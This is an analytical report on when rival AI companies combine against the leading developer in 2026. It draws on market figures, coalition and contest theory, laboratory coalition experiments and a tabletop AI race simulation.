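# Alliances against the leading AI developer: when and why rival labs combine

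## What counts as an alliance against a leading AI developer?

In late July 2026, Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, that asked Washington not to restrict AI models that anyone can download and run. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, and it was ahead of Google and OpenAI on several measures. The two companies may have signed in response to Anthropic's strength or its conduct, or because of commercial interests that had little to do with Anthropic.

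A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. The leading developer, or leader, is the frontier lab that is ahead on some stated measure, and a follower is a competitor behind it on that measure. Followers in other industries have at times worked together against the leading firm by sharing technology, petitioning governments, funding a challenger or going to court. They have also sold the leading firm what it needed. AI companies do both, sometimes in the same year, so an alliance against the leader needs a careful definition.

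### The companies and what they sell

Pejic (2026) writes in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that, until recently, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominated sales of frontier models to both businesses and consumers. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It earns most of its revenue by charging customers per token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions, pay-per-use access for businesses and, since February 2026, advertising inside the chatbot. Google sells its Gemini models, and it also designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud business and can put Gemini into its search engine and phones.

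Meta makes most of its money from advertising and gives its Llama models away. SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX and formerly a separate company called xAI, makes the Grok models. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power through their clouds and rely heavily on other companies' models. Nvidia sells the processors that much of the industry uses to train and run its models.

Several of these companies benefit when models are cheap. Chips are a complement to models, so when models cost less, people run more of them and demand for chips rises. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, makes this point about Nvidia, which announced in March 2026 that it would spend $26 billion over five years on its own open models. 吕 also says that Meta's free models lower the subscription prices its closed rivals can charge.

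### Open models, closed models and compute

A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a licensed partner controls, and customers send it requests through an API (an interface for software). The developer sets the price, can screen requests for misuse and can cut customers off. An open-weight model is a file of trained parameters, or "weights", that anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify. This makes it cheaper and more flexible, as Axios notes, but harder to control after release.

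The most widely quoted figures on what businesses pay for AI models come from *2026* (2026), a report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 US business decision-makers for it in September. According to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), open-weight models rose from 11% to 19% of the tokens that US businesses used in the year to that month, while their share of model spending fell from 6% to 4%. The price gap accounts for the difference, since a million tokens cost $0.13 on average from an open model and about $0.70 from a closed one. Of the spending on open models, 89% went to Chinese models, including 61% to Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot, while 7% went to Llama. So open models put pressure on closed ones mainly through price, and most of the money businesses spend on open models goes to companies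 outside the American industry.

"Compute" means the processors, data centres and electricity needed to train and run a model. Few labs own enough of it. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). According to the investor site inter.capital, its suppliers include Amazon, Google and SpaceX. Two of them sell models that compete with Claude. Cloud companies also resell the labs' models to their own customers, which makes the labs' sales harder to compare.

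### Who leads depends on the measure

Revenue looks like the firmest measure, but the two main figures aren't equally well sourced. Anthropic's comes from a securities filing. OpenAI is still private, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes its figure to a person familiar with the matter. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) explains that the companies also count differently: Anthropic includes sales that its cloud partners make, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some partner sales. Part of Anthropic's apparent lead therefore comes from the difference in accounting, though it's hard to say how much. The lead is also recent, since OpenAI first fell behind on quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

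"Enterprise share" is worse, because the phrase covers several quantities. Menlo Ventures estimates how businesses divide their spending on metered access to models. The payments company Ramp counts the US businesses that pay a given AI company any amount through Ramp's cards and invoices, and Anthropic's lead is much narrower by that count (方, 2026, *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成*). In Ramp's data on single models last summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, with 23% of spending to 11.4%. When VentureBeat asked companies which platform they mainly build their AI agents on, OpenAI came first and Anthropic a distant third (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). An older survey by another venture firm, a16z, gave OpenAI about 56% of enterprise spending. Google's position is probably stronger than any of these numbers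 suggest, since it sells much of its AI bundled into its office software and cloud contracts.

The best available measure of consumer use is OpenAI's count of paying users, reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), but it excludes everyone on the free version. Pejic says ChatGPT is still dominant with consumers but its lead is shrinking fast.

Anthropic became the first major AI lab to list its shares. It filed confidentially with the US securities regulator on 1 June 2026 and began trading on 19 November. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That comes to $81.3 billion, the sum given in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Pejic's higher figure of $107 billion includes a private placement as well. Valuations after the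 first day differ more. The Associated Press put the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at the close, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put it at about $1.3 trillion. At the closing price of $97.17, these valuations imply about 18 billion and 13.4 billion shares, so they probably differ over whether to count stock options and other shares not yet issued. The table uses the Associated Press figure for market value.

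| Measure | Who is ahead | Figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rankings, July 2026 | Anthropic | At the top of most independent benchmarks | Axios |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic $17bn, OpenAI about $10bn | AP; Dina |
| Business spending on metered model access, September 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 岳, from the Menlo Ventures report |
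| US businesses paying for the product, reported August 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic 43.5%, OpenAI 39.7%, SpaceXAI 4% | 方, from Ramp |
| Main platform for building agents, August 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | Marshall |
| Consumer use, September 2026 | OpenAI | More than 100 million paying users at OpenAI; no comparable count for the others | 凤凰网科技 |
| Market value, November 2026 | Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX are all ahead of Anthropic | Microsoft $3.8tn, Nvidia $3.6tn, SpaceX $1.95tn, Anthropic $1.75tn; OpenAI's private target was $1.25tn | ABC News; Pejic |

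The capability row is the least reliable, since a new model can reorder the rankings within weeks. Still, Anthropic is the natural candidate for "leader" in the second half of 2026 based on revenue, metered business spending and, among companies that do little besides build models, market value. It does not lead among consumers, and Microsoft, which signed the July letter, is worth about twice as much.

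### Balancing, bandwagoning and hedging

The terms used in international relations for how weaker states treat a strong one apply fairly well to companies. Balancing means joining with others to limit the strongest party. Two labs that pooled their research to win back customers from the leader would be balancing. Bandwagoning means joining or supplying the strongest party to share in its gains, as a data-centre owner does when it signs a long contract with the fastest-growing lab. Hedging means keeping ties with several competitors to avoid depending on one. 吕 interprets Microsoft's signature on the July letter as hedging, because Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder but also hosts open models on its cloud and doesn't want to depend on a single closed supplier.

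These words describe actions, and one company can do all of them. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and sells Grok in competition with Claude, and Musk, an owner of SpaceX, publicly backed the July letter. It is therefore more useful to ask whether SpaceX is for or against Anthropic in each deal or campaign than to ask it overall.

An alliance against a leader can take four forms. In the first, companies share technology, for instance by backing the same open-weight models or a common technical standard as an alternative to the leader's product. Economists call such a group a standards alliance. It hurts the leader if customers switch, or if the threat of switching forces the leader to lower its prices.

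Joint political or legal action covers open letters, lobbying and complaints to courts or competition authorities. It harms the leading developer through the rules that developer must follow. Economists call it raising rivals' costs when a firm gains by making a competitor's inputs, legal compliance or access to customers more expensive. A coalition can do this more credibly than one company with an obvious grudge.

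Investment and supply are the most ambiguous form of alliance. Money or chips for a challenger may weaken the leader, but the investor often has a contract with the leader too. The last form is an agreement on safety, such as shared testing or pacing, or deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development. In the same week as the letter, more than 1,100 employees of rival labs petitioned the US government to help build tools for pacing, and Anthropic joined them, according to Axios. Pacing would hold back whoever is moving fastest, but it might also protect the leader if followers had to slow down before they caught up.

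### A test for balancing

An episode counts as balancing if it meets three conditions. Two or more companies must act together. Their action must deprive the leader of something specific, such as customers, revenue, a supplier or the freedom to sell a product. And it must follow the leader's rise on a stated measure.

Many hostile or friendly acts do not count as an alliance against the leader. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in 2026, as Dina notes, and that probably took business from Anthropic, but OpenAI acted alone, so this was ordinary competition. Google's supply of computing power to Anthropic is joint action, but it helps the leader. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI supports Anthropic's main rival, but Microsoft first invested in 2019, before Anthropic existed, so the investment did not begin as a move against Anthropic. Shared opinion isn't enough either. Musk's repost of the letter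 did not by itself harm Anthropic.

The case for calling an action an alliance against the leader is weak unless the action burdens the leader more than the companies that took it. A rule that burdens every lab equally may leave the leader as far ahead as before, or further ahead if it can afford to comply and the followers can't.

The timing of an alliance is easy to check, but it is also easy to infer too much from it. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic already led in metered business spending in 2025, with 40% to OpenAI's 27%. Its private valuation was ahead of OpenAI's in May 2026, at $965 billion, and its revenue passed OpenAI's that same quarter. An alliance formed in 2025 could have been a response to the lead in spending, but not to the leads in valuation or revenue. Companies also had reasons to organise in July 2026 that would have existed whichever lab was ahead. That summer,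 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American closed models on several benchmarks, and officials in Washington were considering restrictions on models of that kind.

The conditions leave out motive because companies seldom state theirs, and a firm that joins a campaign purely for profit can still do the leader real harm. As a result, an episode can meet the conditions even if nobody set out to stop the leader. Nvidia, for example, gains from cheap models whoever makes the best expensive one. To tell whether companies were reacting to the leader's strength, reacting to its conduct or simply serving their own interests, one has to ask whether they would have acted against a weaker lab that behaved as Anthropic did, and whether they would have left alone a leader that behaved differently.

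## Why would weaker firms ally, and why might they not?

In 1956, the sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed a theory of who sides with whom in groups of three, and in 1961 another sociologist, William Gamson, proposed a more general theory of coalitions. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) put both into mathematical form.

### Three players, any two of whom can win

Suppose three players have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, and any group with more than half of the total strength wins a prize. Any pair can then win, but no single player can. Gamson's main hypothesis was that people expect a share of the winnings in proportion to the resources they bring. The middle player would therefore get 3/5 of the prize with the weakest but only 3/7 with the strongest, and the weakest would get 2/5 with the middle player but only 1/3 with the strongest. So the two weaker players choose each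 other. The strongest would prefer to join the weakest and keep 2/3, but neither of the others wants it as a partner. Gamson's general rule is that players favour the winning coalition with the smallest total strength.

Caplow assumed that players want control over others rather than a large share of the winnings. The middle player would control the weakest in a pair but be controlled by the strongest, so it prefers to ally with the weakest. The weakest would be the junior partner in either pair, and Caplow left open which player it would join. When Shenoy gave every possible move equal odds, the two weaker players allied two-thirds of the time and the strongest and weakest allied one-third of the time, which is fairly close to the results of early laboratory games.

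The prediction changes if the leader gets a little stronger. With strengths of 5, 3 and 2, the two weaker players together can block the leader but not beat it, so Caplow expected each to try to join it instead. At 6, 3 and 2, the leader wins alone and has no reason to ally with anyone. In this theory, weaker players ally against a leader only if together they could beat it.

This result depends heavily on Gamson's sharing rule. If the players can bargain freely, the leader can offer the weakest player half of the prize instead of 2/5. The middle player, now left with nothing, can then offer the leader 55%, and the counteroffers can continue without end. In *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, Bloch (2010) points out that in a majority game where no player holds a majority, no division is safe from a better offer (in game theory terms, the core is empty).

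The winning pair may also split once the leader is out. A player with strength 3 outweighs a partner with strength 2 and can take everything, and the weaker partner should expect this. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and co-authors find that under simple majority rule, two-member coalitions are generally not self-enforcing, while coalitions of three or more sometimes are. A small lab that helps a larger one bring down the leader may therefore end up dominated by its former ally.

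### Power, threat and profit

Weaker states face the same choice, and scholars of international relations have argued over it for decades. Kenneth Waltz wrote in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the standard statement of balance-of-power theory, that secondary states that are free to choose "flock to the weaker side" because the stronger side is the one that threatens them.

Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, argued that states ally against the most threatening state, which need not be the most powerful. Threat depends on power, but also on how close the other state is, how well it can attack and what others think it intends. Walt objected that power alone fails to explain some of the biggest cases. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%, yet the coalition around the United States was much larger. Walt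 also examined the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan and found that threat explained them better than power did. Walt concedes that threat is hard to measure. It's easy to decide after the fact that whichever state others opposed must have looked aggressive.

These parts of threat have rough business equivalents. Closeness corresponds to overlap between products, and the ability to attack corresponds to the ability to enter a customer's market or cut off its access to a model. A lab's intentions show in its conduct, such as how it treats companies that depend on it and which laws it lobbies for. On this view, two labs with the same revenue could draw very different reactions.

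States also join the stronger side for gain, not only out of fear. Schweller (1994) argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that writers on alliances had neglected this motive. Levy and Thompson (2010) showed in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* that over five centuries European states often combined against the strongest land power on the continent but seldom against the leading sea power. The more concentrated naval power was, the fewer and smaller the opposing coalitions became, and states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

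The cloud company that hosts a frontier lab's models probably sees the lab as less of a threat, much as states see a distant sea power, because both companies earn more as the lab grows. Another lab selling a competing coding assistant to the same customers is more likely to see it as a threat, as states see a neighboring land power.

Firms can bind themselves together more tightly than states can, because courts enforce contracts between companies while nobody enforces treaties between states. But competition law forbids some of the agreements that would help them most. Defeat is less final for a firm than for a conquered state, so fear is a weaker motive to ally. Shareholders in a failing lab can sell, its staff can move, and the leader may buy what is left. The leader is also often a customer of the firms that might oppose it, as Anthropic is of Google and SpaceX, so they would lose revenue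 if it shrank.

### How a follower gains when the leader's costs rise

Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why a firm might spend money to raise a competitor's costs. The firm can gain at once, even if the rival stays in business, because the rival sells less when its costs rise. This pushes up the market price, and the firm sells more at that higher price. By contrast, a firm that cuts its own price to drive out a rival loses money now and recovers it only if the rival leaves.

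An example with invented numbers shows when this is profitable for a follower. Two labs sell the same service. The price starts at $100 and falls by $1 for every unit they sell in total. Each unit costs the leader $10 to supply and the follower $25. If each lab picks its most profitable output given the other's, the price is $45. The leader sells 35 units and makes a profit of $1,225, while the follower sells 20 and makes $400.

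Suppose a new rule adds $15 to the leader's cost per unit and $3 to the follower's. The leader cuts output to 26 units, the follower expands to 23, and the price rises 13% to $51. The leader's profit falls to $676, while the follower's rises to $529 even though the rule raises its costs too.

In this set-up, the follower gains only if the leader's cost rises by more than twice as much as its own. A rule that added $15 to both firms' costs would cut the follower's profit by 44% and the leader's by 27%. So followers should want rules that fall mainly on the leader, such as those that apply only above a certain size or only to the type of product the leader sells. Salop and Scheffman wrote about a dominant firm raising the costs of smaller competitors, and their theory explains a leader's lobbying at least as well as a coalition's.

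### Why a chip seller wants cheap models

Because chips and models are complements, each seller is better off when the other charges less. Suppose customers buy 90 units minus one for every dollar of the combined price of chips and model, and ignore production costs. If the chip seller and the model seller each set their own most profitable price, both charge $30. Customers pay $60 in total and buy 30 units, and each seller earns $900. If an equally good model then becomes available for free, the chip seller can charge $45. Customers pay $45 in total instead of $60 and buy 45 units, and the chip seller earns $2,025.

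The chip company gains $1,125 when the model is free, so it would be worth spending up to that much to make that happen. That is more than the model seller's entire income. A chip company can therefore afford to give away what a lab has to sell, which helps explain Nvidia's spending on open models.

Three things limit this in practice. Free models have to be nearly as good as closed ones, and many businesses don't seem to think they are, since they still spend almost all of their model budgets on closed models. Free models also run on other companies' chips, so Nvidia pays for something its competitors can use. Finally, the leading labs are among the largest buyers of chips, and they would order fewer if free models hurt their revenue badly enough.

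Cloud companies gain from cheap models in much the same way. A follower that sells closed models does not, because it loses customers to free models just as the leader does. OpenAI's signature on the July letter supporting open models is therefore harder to explain than Nvidia's. Google is between the two, since its cloud business can earn back part of the revenue Gemini loses.

### When an alliance leaves its members worse off

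The coalition games above leave out effort. *Gamson's law and hedonic games* (Le Breton, Ortuño-Ortin and Weber, 2007) treats Gamson's game as one in which players care only about who is in their own coalition. Strength is fixed, and winning takes no effort. In a technology race, firms choose how much to spend and respond to what the others spend. Once economists added these spending decisions to their models, the case for allying became much weaker.

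Their usual tool is the contest, a competition in which everyone pays for their effort whether or not they win. A race between labs is similar, since a lab that trains a losing model doesn't get its money back. (Formal models of AI races often treat skimping on safety as another way of trying harder.) In the version named after Gordon Tullock, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If player i spends xᵢ, everyone together spends X and the prize is worth V, then player i expects

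(xᵢ / X) V − xᵢ.

One more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by (X − xᵢ)/X². A player keeps adding effort until that gain, multiplied by the prize, equals the cost of one unit.

With three equal rivals, X is 3x and the condition becomes 2V/(9x) = 1, so each spends 2V/9. Each wins a third of the time, so its expected gain after spending is V/3 − 2V/9, or V/9. Together they spend two-thirds of the prize competing for it.

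If two of them, A and B, ally against C and agree to split the prize evenly, each ally gets only V/2 from winning, while C still gets V. C therefore spends twice as much as A and B combined. In equilibrium, C spends 2V/9, the same as before, and the allies spend V/9 between them, so the alliance wins one time in three. Together the allies expect V/3 − V/9 = 2V/9. If they share the effort equally, that is V/9 each, the same as they expected on their own. C expects 2V/3 − 2V/9 = 4V/9, four times what it expected before.

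The allies do even worse if they can't agree on a split in advance and have to compete for the prize after beating C. In that second contest, each would spend V/4 and expect a net gain of V/4. Beating C is then worth only V/4 to each ally, so they spend even less on it. Together they spend V/25 against C's 4V/25 and win one time in five. Each ally's expected net gain is V/20 − V/50, or 0.03V, and C's is 4V/5 − 4V/25, or 0.64V.

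| Arrangement | A and B spend together | C spends | C's chance of winning | A and B each expect | C expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three compete alone | 0.44V | 0.22V | 1/3 | 0.11V | 0.11V |
| A and B ally and split the prize | 0.11V | 0.22V | 2/3 | 0.11V | 0.44V |
| A and B ally, then fight over the prize | 0.04V | 0.16V | 4/5 | 0.03V | 0.64V |

Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) derived both alliance cases in *Brothers in arms* and then tested them on people, who tried much harder for their allies than these equations predict.

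Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, asked whether the result depends on the rivals being equal. They let strengths vary, made each further unit of effort more burdensome than the last and had the allies fight over the prize afterwards. In their numerical analysis, no distribution of strength made two players both want to ally, and an alliance always benefited the outsider. Similar interests didn't make two equally strong players want to ally either, unless they agreed completely. In one example, two firms pool their research to win a patent race against a third, then have to compete with each other in the product market. Two labs that trained a model together and then sold it separately would be in the same position.

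Kai Konrad, an economist who studies contests, named the problem the "paradox of alliance formation", according to Bloch. It's a paradox because alliances are common. Bloch also asks why the three rivals don't all stop competing and share the prize, since they would do best that way, with V/3 each. For companies, part of the answer is that such a deal would be a cartel.

### What can rescue an alliance

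Firms can overcome the obstacles to an alliance in ways that the basic contest model excludes. Konrad's *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances* surveys several of them, including efforts that reinforce each other, limits on what each player can spend, information sharing and loyalty to one's own group.

A binding agreement on how to divide the gains raises each ally's expected payoff from 0.03V to 0.11V, which only matches what it would expect without an alliance. The allies do better only if the contract also fixes how much each must contribute. The pair then acts like a single firm, spending V/4 against C's V/4, and each ally expects 0.125V, about an eighth more than it would from competing alone. C's expected payoff still more than doubles, to 0.25V. Esteban and Sákovics report, from their earlier work, that alliances may form when members can share efficiently, at least when the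 outsider is much weaker than the two of them together, which is roughly the opposite of a leader facing two followers.

Complementary assets give weaker firms a stronger reason to ally. *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests* (Skaperdas, 1998) showed that two players will ally against a third only if they are more effective together than the sum of their separate efforts. When this condition holds, the weaker players tend to ally against the strongest. But Skaperdas fixed each player's effort in advance, and Esteban and Sákovics objected that free-riding can eliminate the advantage when players choose their own effort.

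*Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (Konishi and Pan, 2021) lets players choose their effort and lets allies' efforts reinforce each other. The degree of reinforcement runs from 0, where efforts just add up, to 1. At 0.5, two allies who each put in one unit get the effect of four units instead of two. For the three rivals above, this raises each ally's expected payoff to about 0.19V if the allies have a binding agreement on how to split the prize. If they have to fight each other for it afterwards, each still gets only 0.06V, and reinforcement has to reach about 0.7 before allying beats standing alone.

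Konishi and Pan also found that two alliances of similar size form only when members' efforts reinforce each other moderately. When the reinforcement is very strong, everyone wants to join the largest alliance, and if everyone does, the contest continues inside it. For AI, this suggests that a company with chips, one with models and one with customers are more likely to ally than two similar labs. When Robert Axelrod and colleagues modelled the Unix alliances of the late 1980s, they similarly assumed that a firm especially dislikes allying with its closest competitors.

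The most promising way to make cooperation worthwhile is for firms to share costs but not the prize. *Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests* (2026), in the *Journal of Public Economic Theory*, distinguishes alliances, which raise the chance of winning but require members to share what they win, from technological partnerships, which make each member's own effort cheaper. Suppose A and B share some basic work that makes each unit of their effort 25% cheaper, and otherwise compete as before. Each now expects 0.16V instead of 0.11V, while C's expected payoff falls from 0.11V to 0.04V. This is the only arrangement considered so far that hurts the outsider. A shared open model or a common software standard works this way, because each member still sells its own product and keeps what it earns.

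Allying can make followers better off when the leader is so strong that standing alone is worth very little. Suppose that each dollar C spends counts double. A follower on its own then expects 0.04V, while two allies with a binding split expect 0.06V each. They gain because they spend less. Their combined effort falls from 0.32V to 0.08V and their combined chance of winning from 40% to 20%, while C's expected gain rises from 0.36V to 0.64V. This is closer to a managed retreat than to balancing, and because it takes nothing from the leader, it would fail the test for an alliance against one. If the two allies would have to fight each other afterwards, C's dollars must count about seven times as much before allying makes them better off. With the steeper effort costs that Esteban and Sákovics assumed, allying never does.

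Tight budgets may matter more in practice. Konishi and Pan cite work by Konrad and Dan Kovenock in which two players with small budgets can both gain from an alliance against a third with a larger one. Few labs can pay for their own data centres, so a contest with limited budgets probably describes AI better than one with unlimited spending.

### Free-riding and defection

Firms can benefit from much of what an alliance against a leader produces without contributing to it. Anyone can download an open model, and a lobbying victory also benefits companies that took no part in the lobbying. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser analysed this problem for NATO in 1966. They predicted that the members would spend too little in total and that the largest would carry a disproportionate share, and military budgets matched this prediction, as Bloch recounts. A large member pays because it gains enough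 to make the spending worthwhile even if nobody else contributes, and the others know this, so they can contribute less.

Free-riding also affects who joins. In an experiment by Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), weakly motivated players had reason to seek out alliances, while strongly motivated players preferred to stand alone. An industry coalition may likewise fill up with companies that want to be listed as members but won't help pay for it.

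Free-riding can also favour alliances. In *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, Garfinkel (2004) notes that when allies put in less effort, the whole contest becomes less severe, so everyone wastes less. With many players, several alliances of similar size can then be stable. The frontier of AI has only a handful of labs, so this effect favours alliances less there than it might in an industry with dozens of competitors.

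Allies may also leave. According to Bloch, writers on international relations describe fears of abandonment, when an ally fails to help, and entrapment, when an ally takes risks because it counts on support and drags the others into a fight they didn't want. A cloud company that backed a lab's lawsuit against the leader might worry about both. An early count found that only 27% of allied states kept their promises, while later researchers who checked the exact terms of each treaty put the figure at about 75%. Part of the difference is that many treaties promise less than people assume, and the same may well be true of corporate partnerships announced in press releases.

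Allies are more likely to keep promises when breaking them would hurt them. A state might lose reputation or face trouble at home. Companies can use penalties, cross-shareholdings or equipment that only works with a partner's product. A promise alone does little. When Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) let victorious allies declare that they would not attack each other, a peaceful settlement became no more likely. An uneven split made fighting more likely. Success can also end an alliance. Ke and colleagues quote a historian's account of how economic cooperation between Britain and France in the First World War broke down as victory became certain and both began competing for German reparations.

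### What these theories predict

They disagree in places, but each leads one to expect something that would show up in public records.

- Followers should combine while the leader is ahead but beatable, and drift towards supplying or joining it as the lead grows. Caplow's reasoning and the naval history both point this way. An alliance that kept growing along with the leader's margin would count against them.
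- If Waltz is right, taking first place on revenue or capability should be enough to provoke an alliance. If Walt is right, alliances should follow things the leader does, such as cutting off a customer, entering a partner's market or lobbying for a rule that others would have to live with. The dates can help to separate the two.
- Lasting alliances should share inputs, such as an open model, a software standard or testing tools, while the members go on selling against each other. Close competitors should seldom pool revenue.
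- One member should pay for most of it, and that member will probably be a company that earns money whichever lab wins. A follower with no chips or cloud to sell should contribute little to open models, even if it supports them in public.
- Open letters should attract many signers and little money. Alliances that rest on equity or long contracts should be smaller and last longer. Either kind is most likely to break when the leader offers one member a good separate deal, or when the leader has fallen back and the members have only each other to compete with.

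## What do experiments and simulation games show?

In 1957 the psychologists W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff used a board game to test Caplow's new theory of three-player coalitions. In *A Test of a Stochastic Model of Coalition Formation* (1968), Shelly reviewed their results and a decade of follow-up experiments, then ran another. Players usually sided against the strongest player, but some experimenters found conditions under which they stopped doing so.

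### A board game for three unequal players

The game resembled Parcheesi. Each player had a fixed strength, and on every turn the experimenter rolled one die for everyone. Each player moved forward by the roll multiplied by their strength. With strengths of 4, 3 and 2, the strongest player always finished first unless two players formed an alliance. Allies combined their strengths and the spaces they had already covered, so any pair could beat the third player. They bargained over how to share the prize.

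In 90 games at these strengths, the two weaker players allied 59 times. The strongest player allied with the weakest 20 times and with the middle player 9 times, and in 2 games nobody allied. Caplow had expected the weakest player to ally equally often with each of the others. The result is closer to Jerome Chertkoff's later revision of Caplow's theory, which predicts that the two weaker players will ally twice as often as the strongest and weakest, although in both versions the middle player has no reason to join the strongest. Gamson's theory predicts only the weaker pair, so it fits less well than the revision. An approach based on the work of the mathematician Lloyd Shapley fits worst. It treats all three players as equally powerful because any two can win, and so predicts that each pair will form a third of the time.

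Stronger partners tended to get more of the prize, but the correlation was low. Gamson's sharing rule is at best a loose tendency.

The same people also played with five other sets of strengths. When the strongest player outweighed the other two combined, nobody allied in 60 of 90 games, and the two weaker players allied in only 8. This supports the prediction that followers stop combining once they can no longer win together. In the other 22 games, the strongest player took a partner despite being certain to win alone, which shows that people sometimes form alliances that achieve nothing. Shelly suggests that players had learned from the other rounds to value alliances for their own sake.

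### When the weaker pair does not form

Harold Kelley and A. J. Arrowood objected in 1960 that the players were misreading the game. If any two players can win together, a player with a strength of 4 needs a partner as much as a player with a strength of 2 does, even though the 4 looks more powerful. They argued that the preference for weak partners fades when people get more information. Vinacke and three colleagues tested this in 1966 by explaining to players how much power each of them actually had. The explanation made no difference on average, but the players who understood it best formed the three pairs about equally often. If that holds outside the laboratory, companies with experienced negotiators should be less drawn to weak partners than students were.

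The strongest player's one real advantage in the board game was winning if nobody allied. In 1966 Chertkoff removed that advantage by using a mock political convention, where each player held some votes and nobody could win the nomination without a partner. The two weaker players still allied most often, in 14 of 24 groups.

Chertkoff then varied the winning candidate's chance of success after the nomination. When the strongest player's chance was high enough, the others wanted that player as a partner. The same coalitions could still win the nomination, but the contest now continued after it.

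Shelly had 40 groups of three communicate only through switches and lights instead of bargaining face to face. Each group played once, with player strengths of 4, 3 and 2. In half the groups, allies had to split the prize equally, and in the other half, in proportion to strength. Under an equal split, a player gains nothing by choosing a weak partner over a strong one, so any preference for weak partners based only on expecting a larger share should have disappeared.

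| Experiment | Games | Two weaker players | Strongest and weakest | Strongest and middle | No alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinacke and Arkoff, board game | 90 | 59 | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| Chertkoff, convention game, baseline | 24 | 14 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Shelly, proportional split | 20 | 14 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Shelly, equal split | 20 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The preference for weak partners mostly persisted. The difference between 11 and 14 games out of 20 is too small to mean much, so people may choose weak partners for some reason besides money, such as not wanting to be the junior partner.

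The same groups also played at strengths of 3, 2 and 2, and the pattern nearly vanished. The two weaker players allied in 17 of 40 games, and the strongest joined one of them in 19. In Vinacke and Arkoff's version, where one player was slightly stronger than two equal rivals, the weaker pair allied in 64 of 90 games. Talking face to face may have helped the weaker players ally, but then it is odd that the lack of it made so little difference at 4, 3 and 2.

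### Four years of a tabletop AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which teams race to build "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In the basic version, two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. The teams divide up their research effort and choose up to two other actions, which they can keep secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice.

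*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Alliances usually followed national lines. The Chinese government and its company often acted as a single team without being told to. American companies also sided with their government, but they expected something in return, such as light regulation, and deceived it more often.

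Joint organisations tended to appear in the middle of a game. For example, American companies worked together on safety research or formed a partnership with their government to develop AI. Towards the end, China often nationalised its company, while the American firms joined a public-private partnership in which they usually kept the final say over deployment.

In "quite a few" games, according to the facilitators, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In one typical case, China and Tencent learned that Alphabet was close to finishing and launched a joint cyber operation to halt the project or steal the result. That would meet the test for balancing, but it depends on a government willing to use force, which a coalition of companies lacks.

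Agreements to slow down or to build the technology jointly were rare, and they often failed. After a treaty, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity would not. No team delayed deployment because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

It's hard to know how much weight to give these findings, because they rely on the facilitators' memories. The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. A colleague gave each of them their own forms to reread, and each wrote down their impressions separately before the three met to group them into themes. That is better than an informal conversation about old games, but it doesn't produce counts, so "quite a few" could mean that runners-up attacked in eight games or twenty-five. A cyberattack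 in the last minutes is also easier to remember than a game in which little happened.

The facilitators also influenced the outcomes. They helped design the game, decided whether a nationalisation or an attack succeeded, and wrote the paper. They compared notes between games, so their three accounts are not independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all of this. The players were unusual too, since most games included people who worked in AI or were training to, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI races.

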